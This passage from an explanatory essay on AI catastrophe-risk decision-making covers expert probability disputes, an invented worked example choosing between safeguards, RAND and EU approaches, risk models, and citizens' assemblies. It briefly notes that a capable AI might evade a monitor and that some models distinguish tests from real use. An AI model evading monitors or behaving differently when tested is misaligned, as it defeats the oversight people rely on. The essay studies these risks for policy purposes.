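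*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defends the estimates more cautiously, arguing that they help set priorities even though nobody has access to an objective probability. Some of the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration would accept that. Rosenberg and colleagues quote one who considered a 1 percent risk high, and another who thought a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance. That is plausible for precautions that require little sacrifice, which may be worth taking at either figure, but less so for drastic ones, such as stopping AI development for decades, which could be justified at 25 percent but not at 1 percent.

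Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger case against relying on any single probability estimate, because no available test shows whether 0.1, 5 or 20 percent is closest to the truth. But an official who ignores the risk for that reason is also assuming a probability, one close to zero, which the evidence supports no better than the others. Even at the skeptics' final median of 0.12 percent, a catastrophe that would kill almost all of the world's 8 billion people means nearly 10 million expected deaths.

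## Working through a decision on an AI safeguard

Ten million expected deaths would justify a lot of spending, but to choose a precaution, an official also needs to know what each one costs and how much of the risk it removes. The example below applies the committees' steps to a choice about AI. The choice and all its numbers are invented, and none of the committees worked through anything like it.

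An official must decide whether to require a safeguard on a powerful new AI system. A catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000,000 units, which could stand for money or lives as long as the official measures the cost of safeguards in the same units. A skeptical expert puts the probability of a catastrophe without a safeguard at 1 in 100,000, a moderate expert at 1 in 1,000, and a worried expert at 1 in 10. A cheap safeguard costs 100 units and halves the risk. An expensive one costs 15,000 units and cuts the risk by 90 percent. The official can require one of them or neither.

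The expected loss from an option is its price plus 1,000,000 times the probability that remains. If the worried expert is right, for example, the cheap safeguard leaves a probability of 0.05, so the expected loss is 100 + 50,000 = 50,100. The average in the table gives the experts equal weight, and the regret compares each option with the best one for the expert who turns out to be right:

| Option | Loss if the skeptical expert is right | Loss if the moderate expert is right | Loss if the worried expert is right | Average loss | Largest regret |
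|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 33,670 | 75,000 |
| Cheap safeguard | 105 | 600 | 50,100 | 16,935 | 25,100 |
| Expensive safeguard | 15,001 | 15,100 | 25,000 | 18,367 | 14,991 |

The cheap safeguard has the lowest average loss, but the expensive one has the smallest maximum regret. An official who buys the expensive safeguard instead of the cheap one has a two-in-three chance of wasting about 14,700 units and a one-in-three chance of saving 25,100. On average, the expensive safeguard loses 1,432 units more. The minimax regret rule doesn't use those probabilities. The Institute of Medicine committee pointed out that each method of analysis comes with its own rule for picking the best option, and here the choice of rule determines which safeguard to buy.

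Both rules exclude doing nothing. Doing nothing is the best choice only if the skeptical expert's estimate is right, and even then buying the cheap safeguard wastes just 95 units. The official can therefore take a first precaution while the experts still disagree by a factor of 10,000.

### What it is worth to settle the disagreement

If the cheap safeguard is the only one available, learning which expert is right would change the decision only if it was the skeptical one, and would then save 95 units. There is a one-in-three chance of that, so the knowledge is worth about 32 units. If the expensive safeguard is also available, the same knowledge is worth about 8,398 units, almost all of it from the one-in-three chance of saving 25,100 units by switching to it. The experts disagree just as much in both cases, so how much their disagreement matters depends on the available options.

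The official doesn't need an exact probability either. The cheap safeguard is worth buying if the probability is above 1 in 5,000, and the expensive one is the better buy above about 3.7 percent. The ordinary average of the three estimates is 3.4 percent, just below that second threshold, so the choice between the safeguards is close. Their geometric mean, 0.1 percent, also favors the cheap safeguard but makes the decision look easy, with a loss of 600 units for the cheap safeguard and 15,100 for the expensive one.

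No real study would identify the right expert with certainty. A study that correctly determined whether the worried expert was right 80 percent of the time would be worth about 4,700 units, and one with 60 percent accuracy would be worth about 1,100. Real evidence about AI may be even weaker, judging by how little the best question from the adversarial collaboration would narrow the gap between opponents' views.

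The official can also act before the study ends, by buying the cheap safeguard now and adding the expensive one later if the study shows that the worried expert is right. With a perfect study, and no chance of a catastrophe before it ends, the average loss is 8,602 units, only 65 more than if the official had known the answer from the start. If a tenth of the risk comes before the study ends, the average loss rises to 9,935, still far below the 16,935 for buying the cheap safeguard without doing a study.

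### Changing the assumptions

Small changes to the numbers can reverse the choice between the two safeguards:

| Change to the example | Average loss: do nothing | Average loss: cheap | Average loss: expensive | Smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33,670 | 16,935 | 18,367 | Expensive |
| The worried expert gets 40 percent of the weight | 40,303 | 20,252 | 19,030 | Expensive |
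| The worried expert gets 10 percent of the weight | 10,455 | 5,327 | 16,045 | Expensive |
| The cheap safeguard removes 40 percent of the risk | 33,670 | 20,302 | 18,367 | Expensive |
| The expensive safeguard removes 75 percent of the risk | 33,670 | 16,935 | 23,418 | Cheap |
| Both safeguards work half as well if the worried expert is right | 33,670 | 25,268 | 33,367 | Cheap |
| A catastrophe costs 1,200,000 units | 40,404 | 20,302 | 19,040 | Expensive |

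With the original effectiveness figures, the expensive safeguard has the lower average loss once the worried expert gets more than about 37 percent of the weight. Nobody could show that a weight of 33 percent is right and 37 percent is wrong. The case for buying at least the cheap safeguard holds over a much wider range of weights. Even an official who dismisses the moderate expert should buy it if the worried expert has more than about a 1 in 500 chance of being right.

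The effectiveness figures are also judgments. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) described the effectiveness of existing legal and policy measures as uncertain and asked 24 US experts about it in a Delphi study. An official would probably also have to get the 50 and 90 percent in this example by asking experts, who may disagree about them as much as they do about the risk.

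How well the safeguards work may also depend on which expert is right. An AI system capable enough to cause a catastrophe may also be capable enough to evade a monitor. If both safeguards work only half as well against such a system, the expensive one is barely better than doing nothing, and both rules favor the cheap one. The worried expert's view is then a weaker argument for the expensive safeguard than it first seemed.

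The last row of the table concerns values. If the loss from a catastrophe is about 11 percent larger than the original figure, the expensive safeguard has the lower average loss. An official could easily add that much by counting some of the people who would never be born. The 1996 committee worried that a single number would hide judgments like this one.

The example leaves out who pays for the safeguard, who would suffer most from a catastrophe short of extinction, and the benefits of AI that a safeguard might delay. It also assumes that one of the three experts must be right, when the true risk could be higher than any of them thinks, for a reason none of them has considered. The National Academies committee wrote that standard uncertainty analysis can't capture such "unknown unknowns", and that agencies can deal with them only by detecting and correcting problems quickly. That is good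 advice for a pesticide, but it would be of little help with AI if the first sign of a problem were the catastrophe itself.

### RAND's assessment for the US government

Governments and companies already make or inform decisions of this kind. Their methods span the four tiers that the 2009 committee described, from default assumptions (Tier 0) to probability distributions (Tier 3). They don't use that scale themselves, and any placement on it is approximate.

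In 2022 Congress ordered an assessment of six threats to civilization: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency asked RAND to do it. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) estimated frequencies for the threats with a geological record. They expected a supereruption about once every 15,000 years and an impact by a 3-kilometer-wide asteroid about once every 10 million years. They gave no probability of their own for an AI catastrophe and called its likelihood "deeply uncertain".

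Their main reason was lack of evidence. They expected to have little confidence in any estimate for a threat so new, even one from a structured elicitation. They also thought that ranking six very different threats by probability would hide more than it revealed. Instead they described how each threat could cause harm, how it could affect human lives, ecosystems, societies and human capabilities, and where people could intervene. Their treatment of AI is therefore Tier 1, a systematic description in words.

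This only partly follows the 2013 committee's advice to use scenarios under deep uncertainty. Willis and colleagues noted that such descriptions could support "stress tests" of proposed actions, but for AI they listed precautions, from human oversight to a pause in development, without estimating how much risk each would remove. The official in the example could learn from their descriptions how a catastrophe might happen, but not whether its probability is above 1 in 5,000 or above 3.7 percent. Their objection to probabilities is strong when the purpose is to rank threats, but weaker here because the official only has to judge which side of a threshold the risk is on.

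The assessment also made judgments about likelihood, even without a number. The RAND team found "no compelling evidence" that AI could take control from humanity within 30 years, and treated accounts of how this would lead to catastrophe as thought experiments. By September 2026, however, a growing number of experts believed that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was possible, according to RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology*. Because the 2024 assessment gave no figure for AI, it is hard to say how much its conclusion should change.

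### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes special duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary code, which includes the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company that signs the code commits to writing scenarios for each serious risk, modeling how the harm could occur, and estimating its probability and severity. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this a major advance because companies often overlook risk modeling.

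But the company can choose how to express the estimate. It may use a label such as "moderate", a pair of labels such as "unlikely" and "high" impact, a range of percentages and euros, or a full probability distribution. The minimum is therefore Tier 1, but a company can go up to Tier 3. In the invented example, all three experts could honestly call a catastrophe "unlikely" with a "high" impact. Those labels would hide the disagreement that determines whether to spend 100 units or 15,000, while a range from 0.001 to 10 percent would show it.

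The code is stricter about some other uncertainties. Companies must forecast when they will have a model that reaches the next level of danger, and may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. They must also leave a safety margin in case their tests miss some of a model's abilities, the model improves later, or someone gets around the safeguards. This margin resembles toxicologists' safety factors, but the code sets no number for it. Companies must also describe the conditions under which their reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. This is close to the 2013 committee's request that the EPA explain how uncertainty had affected each decision.

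The biggest difference from the 2009 framework is that the code has a company decide whether a risk is acceptable, by criteria it sets and justifies itself, whereas the 2009 committee wanted officials to compare options. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company adds safeguards and assesses it again. Suppose the company's limit is a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. By the experts' average, the cheap safeguard leaves a risk of 1.7 percent, so it meets the limit. If the company's safety margin has to cover the worried expert's estimate, only the expensive safeguard meets the limit. The choice of safeguard therefore depends on the size of the margin, which the company also chooses.

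### Capability thresholds

AI companies' safety frameworks have mostly set limits on what a model can do rather than on the risk it poses, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The companies test each model and assign safeguards to each level of capability. For example, a company might require the expensive safeguard once a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack without help. The EU code accepts this approach, since it requires risk tiers to refer to capabilities but makes risk estimates optional.

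A *capability threshold* is practical because the three experts could agree on one without agreeing on any probability, and the company can check it as soon as it has a model to test. It works much like one of the EPA's defaults, so it belongs in Tier 0. The company treats every model above the threshold as dangerous enough to need the safeguard and every model below it as safe enough to do without. The threshold doesn't show how uncertain that judgment is, or how much risk remains just below it. In aviation, by contrast, the US regulator limits the risk itself. Murray and colleagues cite its rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

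Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also begun to use *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that people who set out to prove a system safe may overlook ways it could fail. High confidence is also hard to reach when an argument has many parts. If it depends on ten independent claims and the company is 99 percent sure of each, there is only about a 90 percent chance that all ten are true. To bring the chance of an error below 1 in 5,000, the company would need to be about 99.998 percent sure of every claim. That standard may be too strict, since a false claim wouldn't necessarily lead to a catastrophe, but it shows that an argument can fall far short of justifying a decision to do nothing.

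### Quantitative risk models

Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organization SaferAI, want companies and regulators to estimate the risk itself. They have tried their method on cyberattacks, starting with scenarios that each combine a type of attacker, target and attack. They narrow the 560 possible combinations down to the most plausible and important, then break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that every step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a success. They estimate these quantities for attackers without AI, choose relevant tests of AI ability, and ask experts how the quantities would change if attackers had a model that could pass tasks of a given difficulty. Finally, they combine the answers in a simulation.

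In an invented example, 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed and each success does $1 million in damage, so the yearly loss is $20 million. If AI increases the number of groups to 150, the attempts per group to 20 and the success rate to 3 percent, the loss rises to $90 million, which is 4.5 times as high even though no single quantity more than doubles.

Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between them. Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random and uses all of that expert's estimates. Every expert is equally likely to be picked, so this amounts to an equally weighted average, which one very worried expert can dominate. The output is a probability distribution for the yearly damage, which puts the method in Tier 3. It is below the highest level on Paté-Cornell's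 scale because the simulation has a single loop and doesn't separate ordinary variation from lack of knowledge.

The method has had only limited testing. In one check, the team secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. This is a good sign, but the check involved only one expert, in a field with plenty of past cases. A single model can also take experts up to a month of part-time work, so the team has tried using language models in their place. The language models' estimates were consistent with one another and followed the pattern of one of two groups of human experts. But consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, as with the 241 models that agreed on the risk of catastrophe.

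The team acknowledges further limits, which matter more for catastrophes than for ordinary cybercrime. Its calculations give no probability to paths that nobody has modeled. They also probably understate the total risk where a few extreme events cause most of the damage, so the team recommends modeling those events separately. For loss of control over an AI system, the method has no estimate of the risk without AI to start from. The worried expert in the invented example may be thinking mainly of the cases the method handles worst.

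Murray and colleagues also want to direct research toward the experiments that would most change the uncertainty about the risk, but those experiments don't always meet the committees' test of whether the answer could change a decision. Touzet and colleagues urge analysts to aim for the higher levels of Paté-Cornell's scale in high-stakes decisions about AI. That effort makes sense for choosing between the two safeguards, but would be wasted if the only question were whether to buy the cheap one.

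### Stating ignorance separately

Even a detailed model depends on experts' probabilities, and a single probability can hide how little evidence is behind it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of the sides, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is one in three, but the evidence firmly supports only one in six, and up to four of the six sides could have stars. Lohn calls the one-in-six figure *belief* and the four-in-six figure *plausibility*, and the gap between them is due to ignorance about the three unseen sides.

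Two experts who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent could mean very different things. One might be 25 percent certain that it will happen and 75 percent certain that it won't. The other might have almost no evidence either way, with a belief of 0.1 percent and a plausibility of 99.7 percent. Lohn wants policymakers to ask experts for the strength of the evidence on each side as well as a probability. The answers give a range, as in Tier 2, but Lohn warns that belief and plausibility don't always bound the probability, especially when experts conflict.

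If the official in the invented example treats them as limits, the cheap safeguard is worth buying on either expert's answer, because even 0.1 percent is above 1 in 5,000 (0.02 percent). The expensive safeguard is clearly the better buy if the first expert is right. The second expert's range extends far below and far above 3.7 percent, so it doesn't show which safeguard is the better buy. A Bayesian would buy the expensive safeguard on either expert's answer, since both say 25 percent, but would have much more reason to pay for research if the answer came from the second.

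## Who would deliberate on AI risk

In the invented example, one official alone chose between the safeguards. Anyone applying the 1996 committee's diagnosis to AI would first ask what kind of decision this is and who else should take part.

The National Research Council committee wanted the broadest participation in unique decisions with wide impact, such as the one on Yucca Mountain. A decision on whether companies may build AI far more capable than people would belong in this category. Approving each new model is more like issuing permits for power plants, because officials can reuse most of the procedure. Choosing how companies must measure risk is a policy for risk analysis, like the choice of a dose-response curve.

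The committee also listed signs that a decision will be controversial. For example, people may dread the hazard, distrust the organization in charge, or see that an option will benefit others but not them. The first two signs appear in a survey of 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland, reported in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Sixty-three percent worried that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Only 10 percent had high trust in technology companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 57 percent for universities (EPFL is itself a university).

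Some affected parties can't take part in the deliberation, so someone else would have to speak for them. The committee's examples were infants and future generations, and human extinction would prevent all future generations from existing.

### Six conditions that AI decisions often lack

The committees wrote mainly for agencies that already had laws to carry out. Most management of AI risk is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A legislature can give an agency the power to decide how to manage AI risk in its own country, but that agency can't stop a company in another country from building a dangerous system.

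Officials also have no agreed list of options. They could write one, perhaps including outside testing, limits on release and a pause in development, but comparing the options would be harder. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats two steps needed for that comparison as unsolved: defining acceptable risk in a way that relates to actual harm, and weighing competing goals when uncertainty is high and many effects are hard to measure.

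Exposure data are scarce too. Toxicologists can measure how much solvent people drink. The nearest equivalent for AI would be records of who uses each system, for what, and how often it fails, but Bengio and colleagues note that developers have reasons to withhold important information. A law could make them share what they have, but it couldn't produce data on a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Tests are an imperfect substitute because some models can now distinguish them from real use.

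The 1996 committee thought unique decisions might get considerable time and money because they matter so much. The negotiators on chlorine in drinking water met eight times and returned for a second round years later. AI developers are unlikely to wait that long. Officials can gain some time by starting to deliberate before a decision is urgent and by taking interim precautions, which the committee suggested considering for any lengthy process.

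Officials also can't always revisit a decision about AI. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall an *open-weight* model, whose parameters anyone can download. Officials can try reversible options first, but they can't undo an open-weight release or a catastrophe.

The last missing condition is enough experts without a large stake in the outcome. Many of the people who know most about the leading models work for the companies that sell them. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang argue that evaluators can't reassure a rival company or government if the developers hire them and set the risk thresholds they apply. Public funding for independent evaluators would help. Officials could also let AI companies join technical working groups but not negotiate the rules, as the EPA did with chlorine suppliers.

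### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Most recent public deliberation on AI has concerned its everyday uses. The Swiss survey was the first stage of a citizens' assembly that EPFL and the University of Geneva held in November 2025. Organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days, or about one in 40 of those invited. The organizers then drew 40 members at random, with weights meant to make the group resemble the population:

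| | Survey respondents | Volunteers | Assembly members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 734 | 177 | 40 |
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Clearly on the political right | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The draw reversed the surplus of graduates among the volunteers and reduced the shortage of conservatives. It couldn't correct for traits that the organizers didn't use as criteria, such as a strong interest in AI.

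The members made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and long-term funding for research. They also called for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions autonomously, although loss of control was not one of the five issues they organized their proposals around. They presented the proposals "in the hope that they will be well received", which puts little pressure on politicians.

The county council in Snohomish County, Washington, made a firmer promise to a civic assembly on AI guidelines, agreeing beforehand to receive its proposals and respond to them, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. A radio station had reported in August 2025 that some local governments in the state were using AI without clear policies. Organizers mailed 15,000 letters and hand-delivered about 250 more to social service organizations and care providers,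 partly to reach people without a permanent address.

Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for direct democracy, reports that the county's assembly of residents had 29 members, while New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports 40. Over three weekends in spring 2026, the members approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. They wanted the county to test new uses of AI in pilot projects and to keep people responsible for decisions on residents' rights and benefits. The council received the final report in July and will decide what to adopt. The case shows that residents can agree on detailed rules for AI, but a failed pilot project is much easier to reverse than the release of a dangerous model.

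A *deliberative poll* involves more people and usually takes less of their time. Participants read balanced material, question experts and talk in small groups, and organizers then record their opinions. In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado for *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. They discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, for example in hiring, healthcare and housing. The lab compared their answers with those of control groups of 273 and 67 people. This can help show whether deliberation changed people's opinions, but not whether the new opinions would lead to better decisions.

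*People Shaping AI* describes a forum that the same lab held in November 2025 for 503 people in the United States and India on AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf. Participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks. They were open to medical and financial uses if there were safeguards, such as asking the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. These answers are more useful to a designer than a simple yes or no because they include the conditions under which people would change their minds. The six companies involved were Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were not involved.

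### What AI companies have asked the public

Those three companies build many of the most capable models, and two of them have run their own consultations. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes one from 2023, in which Anthropic and a nonprofit partner collected principles for AI behavior from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas, that model's answers were less biased than the standard model's. This is modest evidence that public input can improve a system as well as make it more acceptable.

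In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 of its users, in 159 countries, how they used AI and what they hoped it would do for them. But a small internal team wrote the new "constitution" that the company published in January 2026, which sets out the principles its models should follow. The team consulted a few outside experts and the model itself, and did not open the drafting to the public.

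In 2023, OpenAI funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised that program, says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. Meta has run larger events. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries took part in one on harassment in virtual reality, and two later forums covered generative AI.

A survey of users leaves out people who don't use the product but would be harmed if it caused a catastrophe. Companies might not ask about catastrophe at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of zero for consulting the public or regulators about what level of risk is acceptable.

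### Expert bodies that assess without deciding

Two international groups of experts summarize the evidence on AI for governments. Neither recommends policies, so their work resembles risk assessment without risk management.

A 2023 summit of world leaders mandated the *International AI Safety Report*. Its 2026 edition had more than 30 writers, and an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations commented on the draft. The countries named include China but not the United States. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also reviewed the draft, but the writers decided which comments to accept.

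Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that "contributors differ on some points", and according to a disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any of them. This allowed people with very different opinions to work together. Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers and Arvind Narayanan a senior adviser, despite their doubts about probabilities of catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who warns that AI could escape human control, was also a senior adviser. Where experts disagree, the report describes the opposing positions, for example on whether new jobs will make up for those lost to AI. It also presents four scenarios for the pace of AI progress to 2030, from stagnation to acceleration.

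The UN General Assembly created the other body in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and UN News (2026) describes their role as "scientific rather than regulatory". The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) represents a "broad consensus", but no member has to endorse every point. The panel is supposed to document scientific disagreements as well as agreement. Governments discussed its findings in Geneva in July 2026, and its next annual report will inform talks in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, a Canadian AI institute.

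These disclaimers make publication possible, but an official can't learn from them which points the members disputed or how many disagreed. The 1994 National Academies committee was more open when it printed both sides of its dispute over defaults. The two AI bodies could do something similar, or publish each member's estimates anonymously, as the EPA did with its 12 experts on fine particles.

Agreement between the UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups, because some of the same people worked on both. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, and at least two other panel members were senior advisers to the report.

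The UN panel represents the world's countries much better than it represents the places where companies build AI. The United States and China have two members each, together 10 percent of the seats, but the panel reports that they have about 90 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers. This distribution of seats is reasonable for a body that speaks to everyone at risk, but the panel has no power over the few governments and companies whose decisions matter most.

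### The case that speed and secrecy rule it out

The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. About 11 months passed between the radio report that prompted the Snohomish assembly and the assembly's final report. At the study's rate, AI systems would be able to complete tasks three to seven times as long after 11 months, so a recommendation about a particular model could be out of date before officials read it.

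Landemore has long promoted citizens' assemblies, but she thinks there may be too little time to start with a global one that meets in person. She proposes starting with an online consultation that would use AI models to interview people around the world and draft a statement of what they want. People would then test the draft in live online discussions, and national assemblies and a global one would revise it if time allowed.

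The first stage is fast, but it relies on the companies' own models to interpret what people say. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and they tended to flatten differences between cultures. The companies would also run a consultation about how to govern themselves.

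Secrecy is a separate obstacle. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that an assembly should not diagnose technical failures, because the work requires specialists and speed, and sharing the details could spread dangerous information. Instead, an assembly could decide in advance how far officials may go in an emergency, and later review whether they stayed within those limits. For example, it might let officials suspend a model for 30 days if they have credible evidence that the model can help someone make a biological weapon. Members could judge whether that rule is fair without learning how such a weapon works.

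This answers much of the objection about secrecy and some of the objection about speed. But rules written in advance may not fit an unforeseen emergency, and a review is no use after the worst kind of catastrophe.

A permanent body would avoid months of recruitment. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends one for Britain. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would create a US council that includes 100 representative citizens, who would serve two-year terms and choose among constitutions for AI. They would first train for three months. But experts from government and industry would compile the materials, so AI companies could influence the members before they started work.

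DemocracyNext, which supports citizens' assemblies, suggests that deliberation could slow decisions just enough to make them legitimate and take safety into account. That would work if developers had to wait for the result, but otherwise deliberation would delay the rules while development continued.

### The case that conflicts over values require it

More evidence can't settle how much risk people should accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. In the invented example, the choice of safeguard could depend on whether to count people who would never be born, or on how large a safety margin the company set. Specialists can estimate the consequences of each choice, but their training gives them no special authority to decide which to make.

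AI also combines several kinds of harm, uncertain science and widespread distrust, the conditions in which the 1996 committee thought participation most useful. But deliberation is unlikely to produce agreement on the probability of catastrophe, since eight weeks of argument between well-informed opponents barely narrowed the gap between their estimates. It may not produce agreement on values either. In the Swiss survey, 37 percent of people felt positive about AI's effect on society and 31 percent felt negative. If an assembly remained that divided, someone would still have to call a vote or make the decision.

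The best use of an assembly is therefore to advise on standards that apply to many models, such as the highest acceptable risk, while officials and specialists judge whether each model meets them. Such a standard can stay useful as models change, and people can debate it without anyone revealing a company's secrets.

A national standard doesn't solve the problem of rivals abroad. Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a *stag hunt*, a game in which all the hunters do best by cooperating, but each will settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. On this view, countries would slow down together if each could check that the others were doing so. Landemore and Tang propose that independent evaluators do the checking and that a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, help set the pace.

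Whether the race is a stag hunt depends on the disputed probability of catastrophe. Suppose a country values a lead in AI at 100 units, a shared, slower and safe path at 80, and a catastrophe at −900. If racing leads to catastrophe with probability p, and to a lead otherwise, its average result is 100 − 1,000p, so the shared path is better only if p is above 2 percent. A government that believed the skeptics' median of 0.12 percent would rather race even if it trusted its rivals completely, while one that believed the concerned group's 20 percent would rather slow down, provided it could verify that the others had done the same.
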